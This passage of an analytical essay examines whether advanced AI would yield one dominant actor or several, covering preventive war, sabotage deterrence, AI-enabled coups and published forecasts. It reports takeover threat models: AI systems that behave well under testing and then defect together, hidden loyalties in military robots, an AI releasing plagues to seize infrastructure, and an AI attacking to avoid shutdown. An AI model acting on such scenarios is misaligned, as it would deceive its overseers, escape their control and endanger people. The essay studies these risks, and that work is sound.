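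Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the third estimate by making credible promises of restraint. They see two difficulties. A penalty for breaking those promises might look severe today but trivial once the country had become overwhelmingly powerful. The country's intentions could also change with its government, or with the experience of having so much power. They think reassurance could still work if rivals were already uncertain about the first two estimates.

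Less drastic reactions also carry risks. A state that fears for its weapons may build more of them, keep them ready to fire on warning, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each makes a disarming strike harder, which can lower the chance of a DSA, but also makes an accidental war more likely.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a deliberate preventive war would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons on both sides. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and China and the United States each seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But states have gone to war before when they feared that a rival was about to become dominant, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile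 crisis. The danger would be greatest if one side could clearly see that the other's AI was improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

War is the second of the three risks in their title. The others are that a country may race and still be overtaken, and that people may lose control of the winning AI. Their argument is informal and leaves open whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. They conclude that a race is dangerous even for the country that expects to win, and that the United States should avoid provoking one, since China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

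### Mutual sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence based on this fear. Under MAIM, states would not try to build superintelligence because they would expect rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing their data centres.

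The proposal assumes that rivals can detect a dangerous project and seriously damage it, that they would rather risk a conflict than let it finish, and that its builder believes all this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that these conditions would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so a state could eventually build superintelligence without a huge, visible data centre, and sabotage would only delay it. Better computer security could also make covert attacks fail, and even countries at war have rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage by hacking. The threat would then depend on missiles, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken suspicion. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, because disrupting training achieves little once the leader has a sufficiently capable AI.

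The two philosophers still think the idea deserves study. A delay would leave more time for safety research, but an armed stand-off might also encourage states to build AI that seeks power over their rivals. They could not tell which effect would be stronger, or whether sabotage would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than an open race.

### When states would prefer to stop

Many people see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive strategic advantage is doubtful, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risks. Each state gets 3 if neither races, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

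They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these numbers, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines when two self-interested states would accept a *moratorium*, a halt to the development of superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk that its victory ends in a catastrophe for both. The paper bases this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. C measures the harm from a catastrophe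 and can be greater than 1.

Suppose the rival is pausing. A state then does best to pause as well if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × Q − 1

Q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and it is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With that uncertainty at 0.1, B is 1.5. For two equal states and a winner who takes everything (W = 1), the threshold is

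(1 / 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, about 8.9 in this case. The table shows the formulas' results for equal states as the winner's advantage shrinks.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
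| 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | never | C below 2.0 | C above 2.0 |

A state pauses more readily when it expects to gain less from winning, so doubts about a DSA favour a moratorium if both governments share them. Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires also favours a moratorium. Doubling that uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the cost at which an equal state would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2. Inequality between the states can prevent a joint pause. If one state has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, W is 1 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's best chance to overtake.

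The model has important limits for comparing one dominant actor with several. Neither state in it can attack or sabotage the other, or respond later to the other's choice. Even if both pause, one eventually wins and collects the winner's advantage, so the moratorium makes the victory safer but does not prevent it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They point to open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and AI safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. American policy has been less consistent, however. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI.

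A model with a single choice also leaves out the order of events. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, in phases that run from neither country having it to both having it. If the gap between the two countries is still measured in months, the phase in which only one has AGI would be short. The lagging country's strongest reason to act could therefore come before that phase begins.

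### Why war belongs to neither outcome

A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead. But states may take the same risks if they wrongly believe that AGI threatens deterrence.

Fear of an AI lead could change who holds power even if no lead could defeat a nuclear power. Suppose the chance of a DSA over a nuclear power is zero, but in 40 of 100 futures a lagging state believes a rival could gain one. In 10 of those 40, the lagging state attacks and a nuclear war follows. In another 5, fear leads the great powers to sign a treaty whose inspectors can overrule any government, which would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In 10 more, repeated sabotage keeps the rivals level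 but close to war. A forecaster who subtracted the chance of a DSA from 100% would expect several actors to keep their power in all 100 futures. They do so without a nuclear war or such a treaty in only 85, including the 10 in which they remain close to war.

The 10 wars don't belong in either column, because the columns describe who holds power afterwards. A nuclear war could leave one state strong enough to dominate the survivors, several weakened states, or nobody able to govern much. Someone who lowers their estimate of a decisive strategic advantage from 30% to 10% must therefore reassign 20 percentage points, and how many go to a stable balance depends on how states behave when frightened.

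## Takeovers that need no lead over the whole world

A nuclear arsenal helps protect a country from foreign attack, but not from a president, general or company director who seizes the government from within and then controls the arsenal. A close race between countries therefore does little to prevent a coup. It also wouldn't stop AI systems in many countries from disobeying people at about the same time, or keep competing companies and governments from handing so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back.

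### Seizing one state from inside

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, coup plotters have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

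AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later attack the government that bought them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion to gain power until a coup was possible.

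None of this requires an advantage over other countries. A president with an army of obedient robots only needs to be the person who gives the orders, even if every other great power has robots just as good. A secret loyalty requires access to the training process and a buyer who fails to notice. Hoarding the best AI requires a lead only over the courts, the legislature, the army and the public at home. Because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, opponents of a coup would probably have AI nearly as good as the plotters' public models. But they would have far fewer chips, and the plotters might have a better secret model.

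A close race may even make a coup somewhere more likely, because more people could attempt one. Suppose each organisation with the most advanced AI has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of staging a successful coup, independently of the others. With three such organisations, the chance of at least one coup is 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9%, and with ten it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. Having more organisations could also improve the defences against each one, but for ten to be as safe as three, the chance per organisation would have to fall from 3% to about 0.9%.

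Kokotajlo has remarked that small entities often capture large ones. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes how these minor European explorers conquered huge regions within a few years, with a tiny share of the world's resources and only modestly better technology and cunning than their opponents. He concludes only that this is "occasionally possible", and warns that a few cases prove nothing about AI. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies against the Aztecs, and Francisco Pizarro had the luck to reach the Inca Empire just after a civil war. Cortés and Pizarro both captured the ruler and tried to govern through him, so they are a better precedent for a coup than for conquering a world of alert rivals.

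Capturing an organisation also avoids the problem of scale. The huge jump in productivity that Christiano thought a small team would need is necessary only if the team has to outcompete the rest of the world. A group that captures a government gains control of its army and tax revenue without outproducing anyone.

A coup usually leaves the world multipolar, because other states keep their governments and weapons. The outcome becomes unipolar only if the new regime goes on to dominate those states, which requires a large lead over them. A coup could help the regime gain that lead, because the new rulers could impose the secrecy that Davidson thinks is needed to gain it.

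Rivals who are close behind could help prevent a coup. Another company's AI could search a military system for hidden loyalties, journalists could use comparable tools to expose a plot, and a government that bought its robots from several makers would not lose control of all of them to a single maker. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits, wider sharing of the most advanced systems and buying from independent suppliers. These measures should work better against company insiders than against a head of state, who might be able to cancel the audits and choose the suppliers. Foreign governments could publish what their spies found, but they could not realistically send troops to help the opposition in a nuclear-armed country.

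A coup by people could also end with AI in charge. One commenter on the paper argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for disobedient AI systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

### Catastrophe without domination

An AI system might be able to do enormous damage without being able to rule the world. Kaj Sotala calls this ability a *major strategic advantage* (MSA), meaning one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophe as serious harm to human well-being around the world, with at least ten million deaths. An AI that could destroy civilisation but would not survive the attack has an MSA but not a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

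Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that an AI can be a threat if it is better at one kind of attack than humanity is at defending against it, even if it is not vastly better than people at everything. In his example, an AI is good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm human defences, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories it has bought legally and takes over the facilities that people have abandoned.

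Such an AI has reasons to hold back. If it depends on power plants that people run, killing them would cut off its electricity, so it has to be able to rebuild. Vadim Kosoy, a commenter, pointed out that this restraint weakens as people automate more of their infrastructure. An AI that cares about people now alive would need a less destructive method, which might take more skill. But an AI that expected people to shut it down soon might attack even if it was unsure that it could rebuild.

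Many actors at once can have the power to devastate the world, but not to dominate it, so a close race could increase the number of actors with an MSA. A close race could also strengthen the defence, if rivals with equally good AI detected an outbreak and developed vaccines in time. As with a nuclear war, the outcome could be unipolar if the attacker rebuilds alone, multipolar if several governments survive, or neither if nobody is left to govern.

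### Many AI systems at once

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control to many AI systems together. In one part of the essay, society gradually loses the ability to steer towards goals that are hard to measure, as AI gets better at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and a company's profit is easier to measure than whether its products do people good.

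The other part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce such systems by accident, because a system that wants influence has a reason to behave well while people are testing it. These systems would cooperate with people as long as it benefited them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause a few of them to fail, and the disruption would make others harder to control. Each system could stop obeying once it noticed that enough others had stopped for it to be safe, so no system would have to organise a plot.

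People might not see the danger growing. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that a world full of AI systems could become hard for humans to understand, because the systems would be numerous and fast, and each would have seen far more data about its field than any person has. Today people usually have to understand a task well before they use AI for it, but AI could take over that step too.

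The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the 2019 essay misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into thinking it involved no armed takeover. Shulman wrote that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so AI systems controlling them could defeat even a united humanity. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong. But he expected people to lose control before AI could beat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He also said his median expectation was that people would make AI obedient enough to avoid catastrophe.

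If several AI systems take control and none rules the others, the outcome is multipolar, even if humans no longer hold power. Shulman imagined a patchwork in which AI takes over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control. The outcome could also become unipolar. Wei Dai suggested that AI systems could merge far more easily than human organisations. A country seeking a competitive advantage might then let one AI run its whole economy, and that AI could eventually gain a decisive advantage over humanity.

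A close race makes it less likely that one company's AI could take over alone. That AI would need other companies' AI systems to join in, or at least not to help people resist, and those systems might have different goals or gain more by reporting the plot. Christiano expected that even in cases where people failed, AI would probably help defend them from other AI for quite a long time.

The protection this gives depends on how similar the systems are. Suppose a takeover requires disobedient AI at all three leading companies, and each company has a 30% chance of producing it. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all three produce it is 2.7% (0.3³). If one shared flaw in training methods determines all three outcomes, the probability is 30%. The true probability is probably in between, because companies use similar methods and followers sometimes train their models on the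 leader's outputs. That copying keeps the race close, but it may also make the systems more alike. Even if all three systems were disobedient, they would have to cooperate and agree on how to share power.

### When nobody tries to take over

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different kind of failure, in which people lose control although no single person or AI is to blame. In his stories, companies adopt software that does most of their managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals differ from their own, they depend on the companies too much to stop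 them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules and boom, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process, whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives whoever leads, and anyone who wanders off catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, and Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

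Christiano asked why the companies' owners would end up with nothing. If each company's AI is *aligned*, meaning it does what its owners want, it can compete as hard as any other and still spend the proceeds on them. Caring for people costs little. Christiano estimated that if an owner saves 95% of income while the world saves 99% on average, the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple calculation gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the owner's wealth grows 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900-fold, so the share falls by about 31%.

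Critch replied that the loss would come from boards that stopped supervising. In his scenario, meetings between a board and its automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considered an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants a clear example of misalignment. Part of their disagreement is therefore about whether to blame the AI or the competition. Christiano thought research on making each system obedient would help most, while Critch preferred research on bargaining between companies and countries.

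A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he called similar. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is somewhat harder and society handles AI more competently, but the outcome is worse. He did not consider the story typical, placing it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts.

Shulman objected that the United States, its allies and China are few enough to bargain, and powerful enough to regulate companies and bear the cost. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that the competition was about to kill them. Shulman admitted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch answered that each change could be too small to alarm anyone. A subculture within one country might care only about efficiency and make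 that country slightly more productive, and a rival would then tolerate a similar subculture to keep up. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century from such a race between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a unipolar world takeover at no more than about 3%.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, named the wider version of this worry *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and thinking. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in all these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area also weaken people in the others, since people without income have less influence over politics or culture. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI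 seeking power.

Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would still own the machines. They would lose their wages but receive income from capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Anyone with money could still choose which culture to buy. The dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them that they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either a small group gaining nearly all the power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

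Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for years. He expects people to set millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either largely solve it or turn out to be so misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He also expects a gradual process to leave people time to respond, though this helps less if the people who could respond are losing influence as it unfolds.

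In the version Davidson found most persuasive, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt those companies' models for customers. The systems flatter their users and sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own, and people who tolerate this behavior gain an advantage over those who don't. People then adopt beliefs that excuse it, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. This version requires many competitors, so evidence for a close race makes it more plausible.

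One of the paper's co-authors argued in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even a perfectly aligned AI representative for every person might not be enough. If several neighbouring governments were in an arms race and each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, compete to make threats they couldn't take back, or refuse to share power for fear of losing it later. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and thought it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Davidson expects them to get easier, because a few parties who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, but nobody has tested this with AI systems that capable.

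In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. He argues that the gradual accounts include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People react to what they think is happening, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the AI exists. This possibility makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but an upheaval might not restore human control. In Critch's third version, people demand that governments shut the production web down, and governments find they can't do so without a civil war.

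*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. That classification describes the cause, but the outcome depends on who holds power at the end. If many automated companies or AI systems hold power, the outcome is multipolar. If a small elite does, as Davidson expects, the outcome is unipolar when the elite acts as one and multipolar when its members remain rivals. If institutions keep running but nobody can direct them, the outcome is neither unipolar nor multipolar.

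## Published probabilities and what they count

Forecasters have published many estimates of when advanced AI will arrive (the AI Futures Project's, for example) and of how likely it is to end in disaster. Very few people have published a probability that one actor, rather than several, will end up in control. RAND's 51% is a share of model runs, not a forecast of this kind. The few estimates that exist come mostly from individuals and small groups on forecasting sites, who disagree about what counts as one actor.

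### Two attempts and three outcomes

The most explicit estimate is in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a 2025 essay by AI safety writer Nikola Jurkovic. Jurkovic expects advanced AI to upset the balance of power between nations, but also expects a stable order to emerge soon after the first superintelligent systems, with about an even chance that it does so by the end of 2031.

The essay describes three possible outcomes. In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and uses it to control the future. In the multipolar outcome, no nation has a DSA through at least the end of the century. The third outcome is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses power.

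Jurkovic first estimates which outcome the leading project will attempt and then how likely the attempt is to avoid a catastrophe. The last column below is derived from the others.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Attempted, no catastrophe | Attempted, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by one nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
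| A lasting balance between nations | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

The last column adds up to a 7/12, or about 58%, chance of catastrophe. Six sevenths of that comes from attempts by one nation to gain control. Jurkovic thinks such attempts are more dangerous because a race leaves little time for safety work, and because other nuclear powers might respond to a secret project with sabotage or a pre-emptive attack.

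These are reasons to think that one attempt is riskier than the other, but they don't determine each attempt's chance of avoiding catastrophe. If an attempt at control by one nation had a 3/8 chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 1/4, the unipolar and multipolar outcomes would be equally likely, at 25% each.

The table also has no category for an attempt at dominance that fails without a catastrophe, though in one of Jurkovic's own multipolar stories a nation secretly seeks a DSA, gets caught, and joins a multinational project under threat. As an illustration, if a fifth of the attempts at control by one nation ended this way, and all of these would otherwise have been catastrophes, the multipolar outcome would rise from 25% to 38% and catastrophe would fall to 45%.

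### The same forecast under other labels

The essay's labels make the multipolar outcome the likelier of the two. Other ways of sorting the same numbers reverse the order.

| Way of sorting | One actor | Several actors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's own labels | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| What the leading project attempts | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Only futures without a catastrophe | 40% | 60% | left out |
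| Every catastrophe is one AI taking over | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Every catastrophe is several AIs sharing power | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Every multipolar outcome is a jointly run superintelligence, counted as one actor | 42% | 0% | 58% |

The 75% is an upper limit, not Jurkovic's estimate. In a footnote, Jurkovic writes that superintelligent AI could produce a unipolar or a multipolar outcome after disempowering humanity, and that both belong under catastrophe. A reader objected that the essay seemed to assume AI would give some nation a DSA before AI itself became dangerous. In a reply under *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, Jurkovic answered that the most likely outcome was the 58% one, in which "the AI takes over" while the nations try to beat each other. The wording suggests a single AI, but Jurkovic gives no separate probability for that outcome.

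The last row of the table depends on what Jurkovic means by multipolar. In one story, the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development into a single complex of data centres and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. That would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which requires only a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The story of the nation that gets caught ends the same way. In another, rivals stop each other from getting ahead until they sign a treaty that superintelligent AI enforces. This could also be a singleton if no signatory could overrule the enforcer.

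In the fourth multipolar story, a nation gains a DSA and then gives up its power so that everyone has a roughly equal say. This contradicts the essay's definition of multipolar, under which no nation has a DSA. The story would count toward the probability that some nation gains a DSA, but not toward the probability that the nation keeps lasting control.

So readers can't work out the probability of a singleton in Bostrom's sense from the essay. It could be as low as 17%, or as high as 100% if every catastrophe were a takeover by one AI and every multipolar outcome were a joint superintelligence.

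### Other estimates of one actor or several

In more recent comments, from late 2026, Jurkovic thought it more than 50% likely that companies would race ahead and start the self-improvement loop within three years, and that several of them would then probably have similarly capable AI researchers. That would be a multi-actor transition among companies. It is consistent with the essay, since several companies could be level with one another while their country was far ahead of every other. Jurkovic also gave more than 20% to a sane global agreement on AI development.

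The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis is much more confident of a single winner. *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis 2021, last updated in March 2026) gives a 75% probability that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. Anthis raised the figure from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, attributing both increases to a general shortening of AI timelines. In March 2026 Anthis moved the median date for human-level AI from 2036 to 2032 but did not change the 75%.

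Anthis says the page gives no arguments for its answers, so the link between shorter timelines and a single winner remains unexplained. The page is also inconsistent about the time between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence, which matters because a short gap would make a lone superintelligence easier to explain. The table gives a 77% chance that the gap is *less* than a year, but the list of changes describes the estimate as the chance of *at least* a year.

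Users have bet on the same claim in the play-money prediction market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. In December 2025, the price implied a probability of 64%. That figure is hardly independent of Anthis's own, because the traders knew his estimate and the market's creator will consult him about how to settle the market.

In the comments there, Anthis explained that the answer is yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. The answer would apparently still be yes if a rival superintelligence appeared a month later and the two then balanced each other for centuries.

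Metaculus has a more direct question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). Its users' combined forecast was 50% in February 2025, from 54 people, and 33% in November, from 59. With so few forecasters, a handful of new or revised predictions could explain the drop. The February forecast came with a range of 17% to 74%, so forecasters disagreed widely, and few of them may have thought the odds were even.

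Two other Metaculus questions are about companies. On will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), forecasters put the chance at 6%. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), which is about dominance of the world economy, the forecast in late 2024 was 7%. Both forecasts are consistent with a 33% chance of a singleton, because the singleton could be a state, an alliance or an AI system rather than a company.

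| Date | Source | Outcome | Time or condition | Respondents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Jurkovic | Companies race ahead and start the self-improvement loop, probably with several at a similar level | Within three years | One person | Over 50% |
| March 2026 | Anthis | A lone superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government | No date | One person | 75% |
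| December 2025 | *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* | As above | No date | Play-money traders | 64% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Transformative AI results in a singleton | Settled in 2050 | 59 | 33% |
| November 2025 | will_aldred | An AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | 59 | 6% |
| 2025 | *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One nation uses a DSA to control the future, without a catastrophe | No date | One person | 17% |
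| Late 2024 | Metaculus | A single AI company dominates the world economy | Five years after AGI | 54 | 7% |

In 2021, Critch put the probability of a unipolar world takeover at about 3% or less, which is lower than any figure in the table and about one twenty-fifth of Anthis's 75%.

Other writers favour one side without giving a number. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers large numbers of AIs of roughly equal power more probable than a single AI that controls everything, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and competitors are close together. Millidge adds that until recently most discussion, including *AI 2027*, assumed a single AI. Jurkovic classifies that scenario differently, putting one of its two endings under unipolar and the other under catastrophe.

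### Forecasts sorted by harm

Forecasts of catastrophe are much easier to find, but they rarely separate one actor from several. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), for a total of 44%.

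The 24 points include AIs that are only partly aligned, a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered plague and a nuclear war. A worldwide regime would be one dominant actor, but a nuclear war might leave none. Alexander's 20% also covers AIs turning against people without specifying whether they would act as a single actor. The essay also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. A pause could preserve a balance between the two countries or be the first step towards a joint authority.

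*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people in February 2026, before a conference on existential risk. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Respondents understood disempowerment differently, and one didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they are today no longer existed.

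In the same survey, 73% wanted more resources for the risk that people use AI to seize power, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards fewer resources for the risk of AI takeover. The question was about where extra effort would help, so the answers are not a forecast that human dictators are more likely to take over than AI. One respondent explained that the answers mainly reflected which problems were most neglected. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion and had recommended memos that argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

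The choice of respondents can matter far more than this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower.

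Some forecasts use categories that do not depend on the number of actors. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) lists five futures proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In February 2025, 220 forecasters gave 12% to AI that fizzles out, 27.1% to a recognisable and mostly good future, 22.9% to a recognisable but oppressive one, 19.9% to a superintelligent utopia and 18.1% to extinction. The oppressive future, for example, could have one world government or fifty separate ones.

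Estimates of coup risk raise a similar problem. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. But a coup in one country usually leaves the other great powers in place.

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

Averaging works when people estimate the same thing and their errors partly cancel, but these forecasters are estimating different things. To see how much that matters, suppose one forecaster with a consistent set of beliefs about 100 possible futures answers three of the questions above.

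| Invented future | Number | One nation controls the world with a DSA (Jurkovic) | Singleton (Bostrom) | A lone superintelligence overtakes every government (Anthis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nation with the only superintelligence rules the rest | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A single AI takes over from humanity | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several AIs take over and share power | 10 | No | No | No |
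| The great powers build one superintelligence together | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One company's AI overtakes every government, but rivals soon catch up | 25 | No | No | Yes |
| Rivals stay level throughout | 20 | No | No | No |
| **Total "yes"** | **100** | **10** | **45** | **70** |

The forecaster gives three different outcomes probabilities of 10%, 45% and 70% without changing their mind. The average, about 42%, is not the probability of any of the three. Someone who saw only the numbers might think they came from a sceptic, an undecided person and a believer.

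Published forecasts also differ in the period they cover. Jurkovic's multipolar outcome has to last until 2100, while Metaculus settles its singleton question in 2050. Millidge's definition allows either a fairly stable balance or just a long period with many comparable AIs.

Properly converting these forecasts to a common measure would require knowing how likely each forecaster thinks a joint superintelligence is, and how many of their catastrophes end with a single AI in charge. None of them has published both. Jurkovic's numbers give one nation a 40% chance if there is no catastrophe, which is close to the 33% on Metaculus, but the Metaculus figure can include singletons that no nation controls, such as an AI that rules after a catastrophe.

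### Why ignorance doesn't mean even odds

Not knowing which outcome is more likely doesn't justify giving each 50%. The *principle of indifference* gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one. It works for a die because the six faces are alike in every way that affects the roll. Here the probabilities it gives depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities.

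If every outcome is equally likely, the probability of one dominant actor is 50% when the only alternative is several actors, and 33% when catastrophe is a third outcome. Jurkovic tells seven illustrative stories, of which two are unipolar, four are multipolar and one is a catastrophe. Weighting the stories equally would give 29%, 57% and 14%, but Jurkovic's own estimates are 17%, 25% and 58%. The number of stories of each kind depends only on how many variations the writer thought worth describing.

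Or someone could apply the principle to the steps of a takeover. An actor has to gain a DSA, try to use it, succeed and stay in control. Even odds at each step give

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

so lasting control by this route would have a chance of about 6%. Nothing about the world differs between this calculation and the one that gave 50%.

Readers can also mistake a set of scenarios for a forecast. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures for advanced AI, including a plateau in capabilities, a concentration of corporate power, competition between states and a rapid takeoff. They wrote the scenarios to help policymakers test their plans, and they explain that they aren't predicting a single outcome. A reader who gave each scenario 20% would be adding probabilities that the paper doesn't provide.

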